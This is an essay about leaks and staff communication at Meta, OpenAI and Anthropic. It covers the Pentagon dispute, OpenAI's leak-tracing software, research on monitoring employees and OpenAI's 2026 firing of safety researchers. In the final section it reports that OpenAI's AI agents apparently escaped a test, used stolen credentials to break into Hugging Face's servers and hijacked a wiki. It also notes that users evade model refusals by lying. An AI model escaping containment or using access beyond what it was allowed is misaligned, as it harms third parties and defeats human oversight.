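Restricting information to small groups can't protect what a chief executive tells the whole company. In 2025 and early 2026 the press obtained remarks that Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei made to their staff. Zuckerberg said he would speak less openly, and Meta dismissed about 20 people. OpenAI announced no new restriction in response to leaks of Altman's messages. Amodei apologised for one of his messages and, as far as outsiders can tell, kept writing to his employees.

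### Meta

Zuckerberg held an all-hands meeting on 30 January 2025, a few weeks after Meta announced the end of its US fact-checking programme and its main diversity programmes. He complained that everything he said leaked, and the press soon reported the complaint. According to The Verge, he added that some subjects were now "value-destroying" for him to talk about, so he would not discuss them. Meta had also told staff that it would skip questions likely to be unproductive if they leaked.

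Zuckerberg himself said leaks were the cause, which makes Meta the clearest case of a leader becoming less candid because of them. Google's chief executive had named leaks as only one of three reasons for cutting back the company's all-hands meetings in 2019. The explanation was also convenient for Meta, because many employees disliked the recent changes and the new approach to questions let executives avoid awkward ones.

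At about the same time, Guy Rosen, Meta's chief information security officer, warned staff in a memo, which also leaked, that the company would act against leakers. Four weeks after the meeting, Meta told The Verge that an investigation had led it to dismiss roughly 20 employees for sharing confidential information outside the company, and that it expected to dismiss more. It said its policy forbade leaking "no matter the intent".

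Meta gave only a general reason for dismissing the 20 employees and did not say what they had disclosed. They may have passed on product plans, and perhaps none of them had recorded Zuckerberg. A policy that ignores intent makes no allowance for an employee who wants to expose a danger, although the law protects some disclosures regardless of the policy.

Andrew Bosworth, by then Meta's chief technology officer, told staff that people often leak hoping to pressure the company to change course, but that the opposite was more likely to happen. He may be right about decisions to which executives are strongly committed, but OpenAI abandoned its exit contracts within days of their publication.

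### OpenAI

Altman's messages to staff have reached the press more often than Amodei's, and many were about competition. In mid-2025, after Meta hired several OpenAI researchers, Wired published a note from him telling those who remained that missionaries would beat mercenaries. That November, The Information reported a memo warning of "rough vibes" as Google caught up. In early December, he declared a "code red", postponing other projects so that staff could improve ChatGPT. After the declaration leaked, he discussed it on CNBC that month.

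Rivals and investors learned from these messages how worried Altman was, but the messages contained little that would help anyone build a model. OpenAI announced no change to how he addresses staff. The company has used software to trace leakers, but no public evidence connects that software to any of these messages.

The leaks about military work were more revealing. On 26 February 2026 Altman told employees in a memo that OpenAI would push for the same limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance as Anthropic, according to Axios reporting cited in Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). The next day OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", with a "safety layer" of technical protections. Because the memo leaked, the public as well as employees could compare it with the contract.

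OpenAI strengthened the contract a few days later. The new terms ruled out deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies, and excluded intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*, drawing on the Financial Times, attributes the change to a backlash from employees and the public. The backlash was against the deal, so the leaked memo was at most a minor cause.

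Altman announced the new terms by posting on X a message he had already sent to staff, in which he admitted that the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Zuckerberg had done much the same when he streamed a staff meeting in 2019. Publishing internal remarks leaves nothing in them to leak, but employees then get a message written for the public.

Altman was blunter at a staff meeting on 3 March, where, according to CNBC, he told employees that OpenAI did not get to make operational decisions about how the military used its technology. Anthropic had publicly said the same about itself, so the leak showed a difference in tone more than in policy.

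### Anthropic and Gulf money

Wired published the first of Amodei's two known leaked messages in July 2025. In it he told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, and he expected people to call this hypocritical. They had grounds to, because Amodei has written that AI should help democracies weaken autocracies from within, and the Emirati and Qatari governments are authoritarian.

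The Information's *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic’s Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley*, a profile from August 2026, quotes his defence. He wrote that never letting a bad person benefit from the company's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". Anthropic later took money from both countries.

The leak does not seem to have changed the investment plan or the way Amodei wrote to staff. Seven months later he sent a much angrier message, also to the whole company.

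### The Pentagon memo

By then Anthropic was in a public fight with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The military had been using Claude, Anthropic's model, under a contract that forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 officials demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons without human supervision, and that surveillance law was not written with AI in mind.

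The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or use a different law to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused. On the afternoon of 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation on X. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal the same day.

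Within a few hours of those announcements, Amodei posted a memo of about 1,600 words on Slack, where more than 2,000 employees could read it. The Information published the memo on 4 March. The Decoder quoted several kinds of claim from it.

Some of Amodei's arguments were technical. He estimated that safeguards like those in OpenAI's deal were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". He wrote that a model can't determine whether a human will approve a strike before it happens, or whether the data it is analysing came from Americans. It may refuse a forbidden task, but a user can often get round the refusal by lying about the data. He also pointed out that the policy requiring human involvement in firing weapons was the Pentagon's own, so Hegseth could change it without anyone else's approval.

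Amodei also wrote that, near the end of the negotiations, the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". He found this very suspicious because the phrase matched the use that worried Anthropic most.

Amodei also wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic because it had not donated to Trump or given him "dictator-style praise", and because it supported AI regulation. He accused Altman of undercutting public support for Anthropic so that the government could punish it more easily, and described much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying as lies. He wrote that his main concern was to stop OpenAI's employees from believing Altman.

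Many OpenAI employees had signed open letters supporting Anthropic's limits, and the memo called them gullible. *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’* (Nolan, 2026) reported criticism from several people who had been broadly sympathetic to Anthropic in the dispute. The leak therefore harmed Anthropic's standing with some of the people Amodei most wanted to persuade.

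Amodei apologised for the memo's tone on 5 March in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026). He said the memo was six days out of date and did not reflect his "careful or considered views". He went further in The Economist's *An interview with Dario Amodei* (2026), saying he wanted to "completely apologise" and had already apologised to the officials he was dealing with. He also suggested that OpenAI might since have improved its contract. He did not withdraw his account of the deleted phrase in either place.

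Amodei also denied that Anthropic had leaked the memo or asked anyone else to. The denial is plausible because, although the memo presented Anthropic as the principled party, it came out while he was still trying to reach a deal with the officials it attacked.

### Did the leak make Anthropic's position worse?

The answer depends largely on the order of events over eight days. Emil Michael, the under secretary of war who was negotiating with Amodei, also wrote the government's case against the company.

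| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 February | Amodei publicly refuses the Pentagon's terms |
| 27 February | Trump and Hegseth announce their measures; OpenAI announces its deal; Amodei posts the memo |
| 2 March | Michael sets out the reasons for a designation in a four-page document |
| 3 March | Hegseth signs the designation |
| 4 March | In the morning Michael emails Amodei that "we are very close here"; The Information publishes the memo; Anthropic receives the designation letter |
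| 5 March | Amodei apologises; Michael says on X that there is no active negotiation |

The leak almost certainly did not cause the decision to designate Anthropic, because Hegseth had announced the decision five days before The Information published the memo and had signed the designation one day before publication. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing to suggest that officials knew of the memo when Hegseth signed, and the designation papers did not mention it, although someone could have shown it to officials earlier, since so many employees had it. Michael's document complained that Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", but he wrote that two days before the leak.

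The leak may still have affected how officials acted on a decision they had already made. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic's Amodei grows up on the job*, reported that the White House had been looking for a way to calm the dispute. People familiar with the matter told him the memo infuriated the administration and encouraged it to carry out the threat. The signature on 3 March contradicts the idea that the leak led officials to sign the letter. But Michael was still exchanging contract language with Amodei the next morning, so officials might have held the letter back if they had reached an agreement. The Economist says the letter arrived hours after the leak. This fits Albergotti's account, but officials may also have simply sent the letter as soon as it was ready.

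Albergotti's summary of the memo is also a little stronger than the quoted text. He says Amodei called Trump a petty dictator, but the passages quoted elsewhere refer only to "dictator-style praise". Anonymous officials may have been reacting to a similar summary, though the leak would be no less damaging if they were.

The evidence that the leak hurt the negotiations is better. The Information wrote that the memo "derailed talks with the Pentagon", though it had published the memo and so had an interest in making it seem important. Axios' *Scoop* said the memo had put the negotiations in jeopardy. Within about a day, Michael went from "very close" to no negotiation at all, which also suggests that something went badly wrong on 4 March.

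But the designation letter arrived the same day, and Anthropic had promised to challenge any designation in court. Those events could have ended the talks without a leak. The two sides may also have been further apart than Michael's email implied. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that people at Anthropic or advising Amodei said they had been very close to a deal, but a source familiar with Hegseth's thinking said there was nothing to discuss unless the company accepted any lawful use. The leak is a reported cause of the breakdown, and probably one of several.

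Michael also referred to The Information's article in a court declaration on 17 March, and the government relied on it in the lawsuit. Judge Rita Lin nevertheless ruled against the designation on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a fair process. Her ruling partly supports Amodei's claim that the motives were political, although it concerned the company's criticism of the government rather than its lack of donations.

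Relations with the White House improved quickly. Axios reported that Amodei met Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, on 17 April. It also reported that by the end of the month officials were drafting guidance that would let agencies bypass the designation and use Anthropic's new models. Mythos, the most powerful of these models, gave the government a strong reason to repair relations regardless of what Amodei had written.

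The leak did no obvious commercial damage. Around the time of publication, Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $19 billion, up from $14 billion a few weeks earlier, and Claude had briefly been the most downloaded free app in Apple's store. Anthropic's public stand had attracted many of the new users before the memo came out. Some investors were still frustrated. One person told Reuters that the company had "an ego and diplomacy problem", though the complaint was about Amodei's handling of the negotiations in general.

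### How Amodei has addressed staff since

Albergotti thought the episode might make Amodei "more mature and calculating". He argued that the memo was bound to leak and that employees already knew Amodei's opinion from his public protest. The claim that the leak was inevitable seems easier to make in hindsight, since Heath could find only one earlier leak of this kind.

Amodei had once been far more cautious about written messages. When he worked at OpenAI, according to The Information's profile, he often wrote memos on a computer with no network connection and gave colleagues printed copies. He feared that China or Russia would break into the company and steal its research. His teams also kept many of their Slack channels and code repositories private, which annoyed colleagues who were used to sharing everything. Given those habits, he probably knew that posting to 2,000 people was risky,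 but either trusted them or was too angry to think about it.

Amodei's fortnightly company talks, which employees call "Dario Vision Quests", continued after the leak. The August profile described him still speaking frankly about politics and war at these talks and arguing with employees on Slack. In November a Washington Post article, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), described the same meetings and "long memos posted in Slack". Anthropic has not announced a search for the memo's leaker or any new rule in response to the leak.

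He therefore appears to have kept the same form of communication with staff after the leak. Only employees could tell whether he has become more careful about what he says, for example by writing less about Altman or Trump. The Post interviewed more than a dozen people, including current employees. They spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation. The interviews suggest that Anthropic's staff now talk to reporters more than the company's reputation implied.

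Any future change will be harder to attribute to the leak because Anthropic went public in November 2026. A listed company's chief executive can move its share price with a remark about a product or a contract. If Amodei starts telling his staff less, advice from securities lawyers will be as likely a reason as the memo.

### Files left in public view

Anthropic also exposed unpublished files by accident. In late March 2026, Fortune found close to 3,000 of them in a data store that anyone could search. They included a draft announcement of Mythos, which Anthropic had not yet made public. The company blamed human error in setting up its publishing system, and closed off public access after Fortune contacted it.

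Days later Anthropic released a version of Claude Code, its coding agent, that included a file outsiders could use to reconstruct roughly half a million lines of the program's source code. The company called this a packaging error, not a security breach. It said no customer data or passwords had leaked and that it was introducing measures to prevent a repeat. People had already copied the code widely, so these measures protected only later versions.

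These leaks came from careless insiders, as CISA uses the term, and probably gave competitors more useful information than any of Amodei's messages. The Claude Code leak showed how Anthropic had built a successful product, and the draft revealed a model before its launch. Neither exposed model weights. Such leaks are also much simpler to prevent, because software can keep new files private by default and refuse to publish a package that contains internal code. Anthropic did not need to find a culprit or restrict what employees may read, and it stated the reason for its new measures directly.

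### What leaks reveal, and what they discourage

Leaked remarks can reveal things the public has good reason to know. Goldman (2026), in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*, argued that Amodei's contempt for Altman matters because governments have largely left AI companies to regulate themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models for dangers, and such cooperation depends partly on whether their leaders can work together. Amodei's account of the phrase about bulk data also gave outsiders a specific question to ask about OpenAI's contract.

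It is less clear that such leaks show what leaders really think. People write things in anger that they would not defend a week later, and Amodei says that is what happened. His explanation is hard to accept in full for his remarks about Altman. According to The Information's profile, opposition to Altman had united Anthropic's founders from the start, and employees joked about how preoccupied with him Amodei was. The memo may have exaggerated the hostility, but the hostility existed long before it.

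Amodei's private and public views on the dangers of AI have been close. In a 2022 memo that the Post found in court records, he put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or permanently stunt humanity at 20 to 30 per cent. In public he has given a 25 per cent chance that AI will go "really, really badly". The two statements do not describe quite the same outcome, but the memo is not evidence that his public warnings were marketing.

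Zuckerberg's decision to leave out subjects that might leak is the strongest evidence that leaks make leaders less candid. It also kept those subjects from employees who had never leaked anything. Amodei's conduct suggests that leaks don't always have this effect. The frequency of leaks may explain the difference, since Zuckerberg expected everything he said to get out, while Amodei had seen two long messages leak in about eight months. Anthropic also screens recruits for cultural fit, and Amodei has more to lose by saying less, because he leads the company largely through essays and talks.

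Leaders can also explain their reasons candidly without sharing their opinions of other people. Amodei's explanation of why a contract clause mattered and why a technical safeguard might fail was useful to Anthropic's staff. They did not need his remarks about OpenAI's employees, which were among the most quoted parts of the memo and the hardest for him to defend. If he had left those remarks out, a leak would still have angered the Pentagon, but he would have had less to apologise for.

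## 2026: software that traces leakers, and what monitoring does to staff

OpenAI has reportedly built software to trace the sources of leaks to the press. The software can shorten a list of suspects, but how much depends on how many people could read the leaked material. Most of the people left on the list will usually be innocent.

### OpenAI's leak-tracing tool

In February 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI's security staff were using a "special version" of ChatGPT to trace leaks. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* describes how the security team feeds published articles about OpenAI's internal affairs into the software, which can search company documents and employees' Slack messages and email. The software then finds files or channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them. Palazzolo wrote in *Source*, the original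 report, that the tool checks articles against access logs.

Those two descriptions could produce very different lists. If hundreds of people have permission to open a file but only twenty opened it, an access log would rule out the rest.

The account rests entirely on one person with knowledge of the matter. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way or what makes this version of ChatGPT special. The Decoder pointed to an AI agent that OpenAI engineers had recently presented, which answers employees' questions about company data and draws on Slack messages and Google Docs. The connection is a guess, but it is plausible because a tool that finds past discussions for engineers can also find the one behind a news story.

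Because OpenAI relies on Slack, such a tool has many messages to search. Investigators could already search for a quoted phrase by hand, but a language model can also match a reporter's paraphrase to the original message, and can do so for every article about the company. Since these searches take less work, a company may investigate minor leaks it would once have ignored.

### Investigators for insider risk

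OpenAI was recruiting for this kind of work by January 2024, when it was advertising for an insider-risk investigator, according to MSPoweruser's *OpenAI now hires investigators to crack down on leakers from inside*. The article presented the job as a response to leaks, but neither of its two examples involved OpenAI insiders. In one, ChatGPT users had found other people's private data in their chats, which OpenAI blamed on unauthorised logins from Sri Lanka. In the other, outsiders had obtained the instructions behind custom chatbots.

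OpenAI gave a different reason in its job advertisement *Technical Insider Risk Investigator*, which, as it appeared in August 2024, called the job part of "our commitment to the White House" and did not mention the press. In July 2023, OpenAI and other AI companies had promised the White House that they would invest in safeguards against insider threats, mainly to protect model weights. The investigator would combine data from several sources to spot threats, look into suspicious activity and oversee controls on data leaving the company.

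Two other advertisements, both from OpenAI, are more specific. The *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* would write and adjust rules for detecting abuse of access and theft of intellectual property, for up to $385,000 a year plus equity. The *Secure Manufacturing & Stealth Investigator* would be paid up to $425,000 to investigate matters including "suspected leaks", in a job that covers unreleased products, prototypes and confidential hardware. The investigator would compare door records, device logs and shipping records with data on how employees communicate, much as Apple's investigators did when they followed parts through its factories.

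In all three jobs, the investigator works with the legal and human resources departments, which both represent the company. None of the advertisements mentions checking whether a suspect is a whistleblower, though job advertisements don't set policy. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy forbids retaliation, but the company has not publicly explained how its investigators apply it.

### How far access lists can narrow a search

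Suppose one person at a company of 3,000 leaks three documents, and each document was open to a different random tenth of the staff. About 300 innocent people could have read the first document, about 30 of them could also have read the second, and about three could have read all three. That leaves investigators with roughly four suspects, including the leaker. A fourth such leak would leave the leaker as the only suspect about three times out of four.

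Access is rarely random in practice. Executives, their assistants and people who work across many projects may be able to read almost everything. If the same 200 people are among the 300 readers of every leaked document, the list of suspects never falls below 200. It does not shrink at all if the leaks are messages to the whole company.

| Leaks so far | Innocent people with access to all of them, if each document was open to a random tenth | If 200 of the 300 readers are the same each time | If each message went to everyone |
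|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 300 | About 300 | About 3,000 |
| 2 | About 30 | About 204 | About 3,000 |
| 3 | About 3 | About 200 | About 3,000 |

The tool would therefore help little with many of the leaks that embarrassed AI companies' chief executives. Sam Altman's remarks at a staff meeting on 3 March 2026 reached CNBC within weeks of the report about the tool, and a list of everyone who heard them would have been very long.

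Finding a leaker is also harder when the same fact appears in several internal documents. If each leaked fact appeared in three documents, each open to a random tenth of the staff, about 27 per cent of employees could have read it. After three leaks, about 60 innocent people would remain on the list instead of three.

A short list can also omit the leaker. If two employees leaked different documents, each may have had access to only some of the three, but the search would still return about three innocent people. The same thing happens if the leaker heard the information from a colleague or photographed someone else's screen. Investigators who assume the leaker is on the list could then settle on whichever innocent person seems most disgruntled.

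Dividing information into compartments makes leaks easier to trace, but it also brings suspicion on employees whose jobs require access to many compartments. A safety reviewer who reads reports on every new model will be on the list of possible sources for many leaks, even if they have never spoken to a journalist.

### Why most people a detector flags are innocent

A company can also look for suspicious behaviour before anything leaks, such as unusual downloads or searches for files outside a person's job. Suppose five of the 3,000 employees are leaking, and a detector catches 90 per cent of leakers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everyone else. On average, it would flag 4.5 leakers and about 60 of the 2,995 innocent employees, so only about 7 per cent of the people flagged would be leakers.

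This happens because leakers are so rare. With only five leakers among thousands of innocent people, even a small error rate flags more innocent people than leakers. The 90 and 2 per cent figures are invented, because OpenAI has not published the accuracy of its detection rules, and they are probably generous. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.2 per cent would help much more than catching every leaker. At that lower rate, about 43 per cent of those flagged would be guilty.

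Frequent checks make the harm to innocent employees worse. If the company ran the original detector every month and each month's false alarms fell on people at random, about 645 innocent employees would come under suspicion at least once in a year. In practice the same people would probably set it off repeatedly, because some jobs involve odd hours and large downloads. Fewer people would be affected, but each would look guiltier every month.

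The detector is more useful once investigators have narrowed the search by other means. Suppose two leaks had narrowed the list to one leaker and 30 innocent people. The detector would have a 90 per cent chance of flagging the leaker and would flag an average of 0.6 innocent people, so a flagged employee would have about a 60 per cent chance of being the leaker. This assumes that the two kinds of evidence are independent, but often they are not, because someone who reads widely for work will appear on many access lists and also look unusual to the detector.

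Even at 60 per cent, two in five flagged employees would be innocent. Such a result may justify a closer look at the logs, but not a dismissal.

### What monitoring does to employees

False suspicion harms the people suspected, but monitoring may also affect employees who are never questioned. Much of the evidence comes from meta-analyses of studies on monitoring at ordinary workplaces. Most of these studies examine job performance, and none of those described here measured leaks to the press.

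*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) combined 73 samples totaling 17,512 people. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 samples. Both report effects as correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The brackets show the range that probably contains the true average.

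| Outcome | 2020 meta-analysis | 2022 meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08) | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) |
| Performance | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12) | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) |
| Feeling that the employer invades one's privacy | 0.34 (0.04 to 0.64) | – |
| Loafing, rule-breaking and other harmful behaviour | – | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) |

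Both teams found that monitored employees were somewhat more stressed and, overall, did not clearly work better. The teams searched much the same literature, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The link between monitoring and privacy is the largest in the table but comes from only four samples.

The figure for harmful behaviour bears most directly on security. More monitoring is associated with slightly more of it, but the correlation is only 0.09, which means that monitoring accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation. The figure also comes from only 11 samples, all of which relied on reports by employees or their co-workers. Only one of those studies took place in a laboratory, so part of the link may arise because companies install monitoring when their staff already misbehave.

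Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, tried to determine whether monitoring leads to rule-breaking or rule-breaking leads to monitoring. They first surveyed more than 100 American employees and found that monitored employees were more likely to ignore instructions, steal office equipment and work slowly on purpose. They then gave 200 other employees a series of tasks and told half that they would be electronically monitored. When the researchers gave everyone a chance to cheat, that half cheated more.

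Thiel and colleagues attribute this to people feeling less responsible for their actions. Monitored participants were more likely to say that the person in charge of the surveillance was responsible for how they behaved. The researchers also varied how respectfully the administrator treated participants and whether participants received a promised cash reward. Monitored participants who felt fairly treated cheated less. The article gives no effect sizes, so it is better evidence that monitoring can backfire than of how often it does. People doing short tasks for a researcher also have much less to lose than an engineer with a career and shares.

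Other experiments found that monitoring works. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) studied 392 restaurants whose owners installed theft-detection software at different dates, which let the researchers separate the software's effect from general trends. Theft fell and productivity rose, mainly because existing workers changed their behaviour rather than because thieves left. Revenue rose by about 7 per cent, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *IT monitoring effective in deterring restaurant fraud*.

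MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators* describes a similar result among 768 employees of a telemarketing company. They earned bonuses for securing donation pledges, and managers called some donors back to catch invented pledges. When the company made these checks seem less frequent than they were, cheating rose.

The restaurant and telemarketing companies watched for one specific act, and a worker who committed it risked losing money or a job. Thiel and colleagues accept that monitoring can deter such misconduct, but they think it is more likely to backfire where an employer also has to rely on people's consciences.

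An AI company can record some kinds of leaks but not others. Software can record the copying of model weights, so logs and alarms may well deter it. A conversation with a reporter on a personal phone leaves no record in the company's systems, so the company depends on employees' loyalty to prevent it. Searching employees' messages might deter careless leakers but make the others less loyal and more cautious.

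*Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct* (Burbano and Chiles, 2021) gives some reason to worry about that loyalty. In its experiment, an ethics code reduced misconduct, but most of the benefit disappeared when workers learned they were being monitored. There was suggestive evidence that the workers felt less trusted. This fits the case for positive deterrence, and it may apply especially to companies that ask staff to keep secrets for the sake of a mission.

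The settings in this research differ from an AI laboratory. Much of the field research took place in call centres, and Siegel and colleagues mention one experiment in which students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. No published study shows whether the report about the leak-tracing tool made OpenAI's staff more anxious, more discreet or less willing to raise concerns. It is reasonable to infer a chilling effect there, which could occur even if the tool had never caught anyone.

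### Why security staff want the logs

Security staff can reply that without access logs a company may never learn what a thief took. Google traced Linwei Ding's earlier uploads through network records it already had. Such an investigation also avoids much of the problem with behavioural detectors, because it starts from a known event rather than searching thousands of people for signs of guilt.

Logs can also protect employees. An employee under suspicion can use them to show that they never opened the file. If an outsider took over their account, they can point to a login from a place they have never been. Without logs, managers would have to rely more on gossip and on who seemed unhappy.

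Some of the pressure for better security at OpenAI has also come from its own staff. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that some employees raised concerns internally before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022.

These are good reasons to record who opens model weights, code and descriptions of secret methods, but weaker reasons to search everyone's email after a newspaper quotes an awkward remark. Searching email is also more invasive. In the classification that Ravid and colleagues use, tracking the content of personal email is among the most invasive forms of monitoring, and recording how someone performs a task is among the least. Work email falls somewhere between the two, but employees who use Slack all day will inevitably discuss private matters there.

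### Protecting whistleblowers from the search

Leak tracing works best when few people know the information. If only twelve of a company's 3,000 employees have read a report on a failed safety test, an article about it leaves twelve suspects, while an article about a speech to the whole company leaves all 3,000. The software is therefore more likely to identify someone who reveals a closely held danger than someone who passes on gossip from a staff meeting.

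The software could also undermine a company's own reporting channels. A manager trying to identify the author of an anonymous complaint could paste in the complaint instead of a news article. There is no evidence that OpenAI has done this. But staff can't rule out the possibility, and a promise of anonymity does little to encourage reporting if they don't believe it.

The most reliable protection would be to keep the company's anonymous channel outside the systems the tool can search, and to block the tool from searching messages to lawyers and regulators. A written ban on such searches is weaker, because the people who might want to break it may also be the people who enforce it.

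A company could also limit the grounds for a search, allowing one for stolen weights or code but not for an embarrassing quotation. For anything in between, it could require two people to approve the search, as RAND recommends for changes to sensitive code. One of them should work outside the security team and have no connection with the managers the article criticises. Before the search, a lawyer with no part in disciplining staff could check whether whistleblower law might protect the disclosure. The law rarely protects people who go to the American press, so this check would not help most of them, but it might stop the company from exposing someone who had also gone to a regulator.

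Everyone on a short list of suspects may be innocent, so investigators should need separate evidence before they accuse anyone on it, and the accused should be able to see and answer that evidence. In the meantime, the company could suspend a suspect's access to the most dangerous files without treating them as guilty. If the software also recorded every search, directors or an outside auditor could see how often the security team used it, for what, and how many suspects turned out to be innocent.

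Deleting old records protects privacy but can destroy evidence. If Google had kept its network logs for only a year, it would have lost the evidence of Ding's first uploads. A company could keep logs of access to weights and code for several years and delete the content of ordinary messages much sooner, since messages reveal the most about people's opinions and private lives.

Thiel and colleagues recommend giving employees a say in when monitoring is appropriate and then keeping to those limits. Their example is Symphony, a messaging service for financial firms, which lets managers monitor conversations only as far as record-keeping and the law require. Ravid and colleagues found that staff had more positive attitudes where monitoring was more open and less invasive. Security teams have reason to keep their exact detection rules secret, because a thief could use them to avoid being caught.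 They could still tell staff who may order a search, which systems it covers and which are off limits.

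## Autumn 2026: three dismissals and a planted recording device at OpenAI

In the week of 28 September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. That same week, its staff found an audio recorder hidden behind a television in an executive conference room, and federal agents later arrested one of the company's engineers. No public information connects the two cases. The researchers deny wrongdoing and the engineer has yet to stand trial, which means that much of what the public knows about either case consists of accusations and responses to them.

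### The Hugging Face investigation

According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI revealed in July that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers, and it brought in METR, a non-profit evaluator, to investigate.

Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, two of the people OpenAI dismissed, had worked on the company's own inquiry into the break-in. Korbak was its technical contact for METR. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

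METR published a detailed report in late August, and people were soon arguing about how much OpenAI had let it see. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) said that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had six days inside the company, and that critics thought METR had too little time and access. On 9 September, US senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Sam Altman that he was troubled by reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of its agents' failures. He also cited changes that had reportedly made OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, harder to audit.

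Outsiders had some reason to want more information than OpenAI volunteered. In another incident, its agents hijacked a German wiki site, and the company reportedly knew about this for months before independent researchers revealed it. OpenAI has conceded that it needs clearer standards for disclosing such incidents.

### What the three say OpenAI told them

The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. It said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI told the newspaper they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Bloomberg added that at least some of the information was about the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, according to Nolan.

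On 8 October the three published a four-page letter. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which relays reports by TechCrunch and CNBC, they addressed it to three bodies at OpenAI: the Mission Advisory Council, the Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee. Each also posted a short account on X.

| Researcher | Account of the reason | Defence |
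|---|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI told him, aloud and not in writing, that it was the way he communicated with METR | "Talking to METR was my job" |
| Wang | OpenAI told her it was because she had accessed an executive's email | The company gave her the access for recruiting, and she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department did not finish the job |
| Balesni | He believes all three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests | He removed sensitive details from materials on AI monitoring before he shared them |

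OpenAI replied on X the next day that "a thorough investigation" had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). The company called this a "significant breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. It did not tie the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

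Those statements neither confirm nor contradict what Korbak says he heard. They are broad enough to cover both a researcher who told an auditor too much and a manager who opened someone else's mail, which are quite different offences. OpenAI may have found three separate breaches among colleagues at about the same time. Or it may have started with one question and searched more widely, as Leopold Aschenbrenner said happened to him before his dismissal in 2024. People who handle sensitive material every day will sometimes break a rule, so a wide search of their records is likely to find something. That wouldn't make the violations trivial, but it would matter whether OpenAI had let similar ones pass.

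Wang's case looks the easiest to settle. By her account, OpenAI failed at the elementary task of closing access that an employee no longer needed. But an employee isn't entitled to keep using access just because it was left open. Her case depends on whether she opened the executive's mail after the recruiting work ended, and why. The mail system's logs and the date of her request to the IT department would be enough to establish most of this.

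Korbak's case is harder to judge because both sides could have a point. A description of how OpenAI's systems fit together would help an attacker, so the company has good reason to control who gets one. But an investigator trying to work out how AI agents got out of a test and onto the internet would need some of the same information. If this is the information Bloomberg meant, and Korbak shared it, the dispute comes down to the terms of METR's access. His role authorised him to talk to METR, but not necessarily to send it whatever he thought useful. But if OpenAI never told him what he could share, it can hardly call its policies clear.

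### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI has not disclosed its specific reasons for any of the three dismissals. Outsiders don't know which rules it applied, what information was involved or whether the disclosure did any damage.

An employer has legitimate reasons to say little publicly about people it has dismissed. It may owe them privacy or expect a lawsuit, and fully describing a mishandled secret would spread it further. It can still give the employees themselves a written explanation. Korbak says he didn't get one, that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out of the building.

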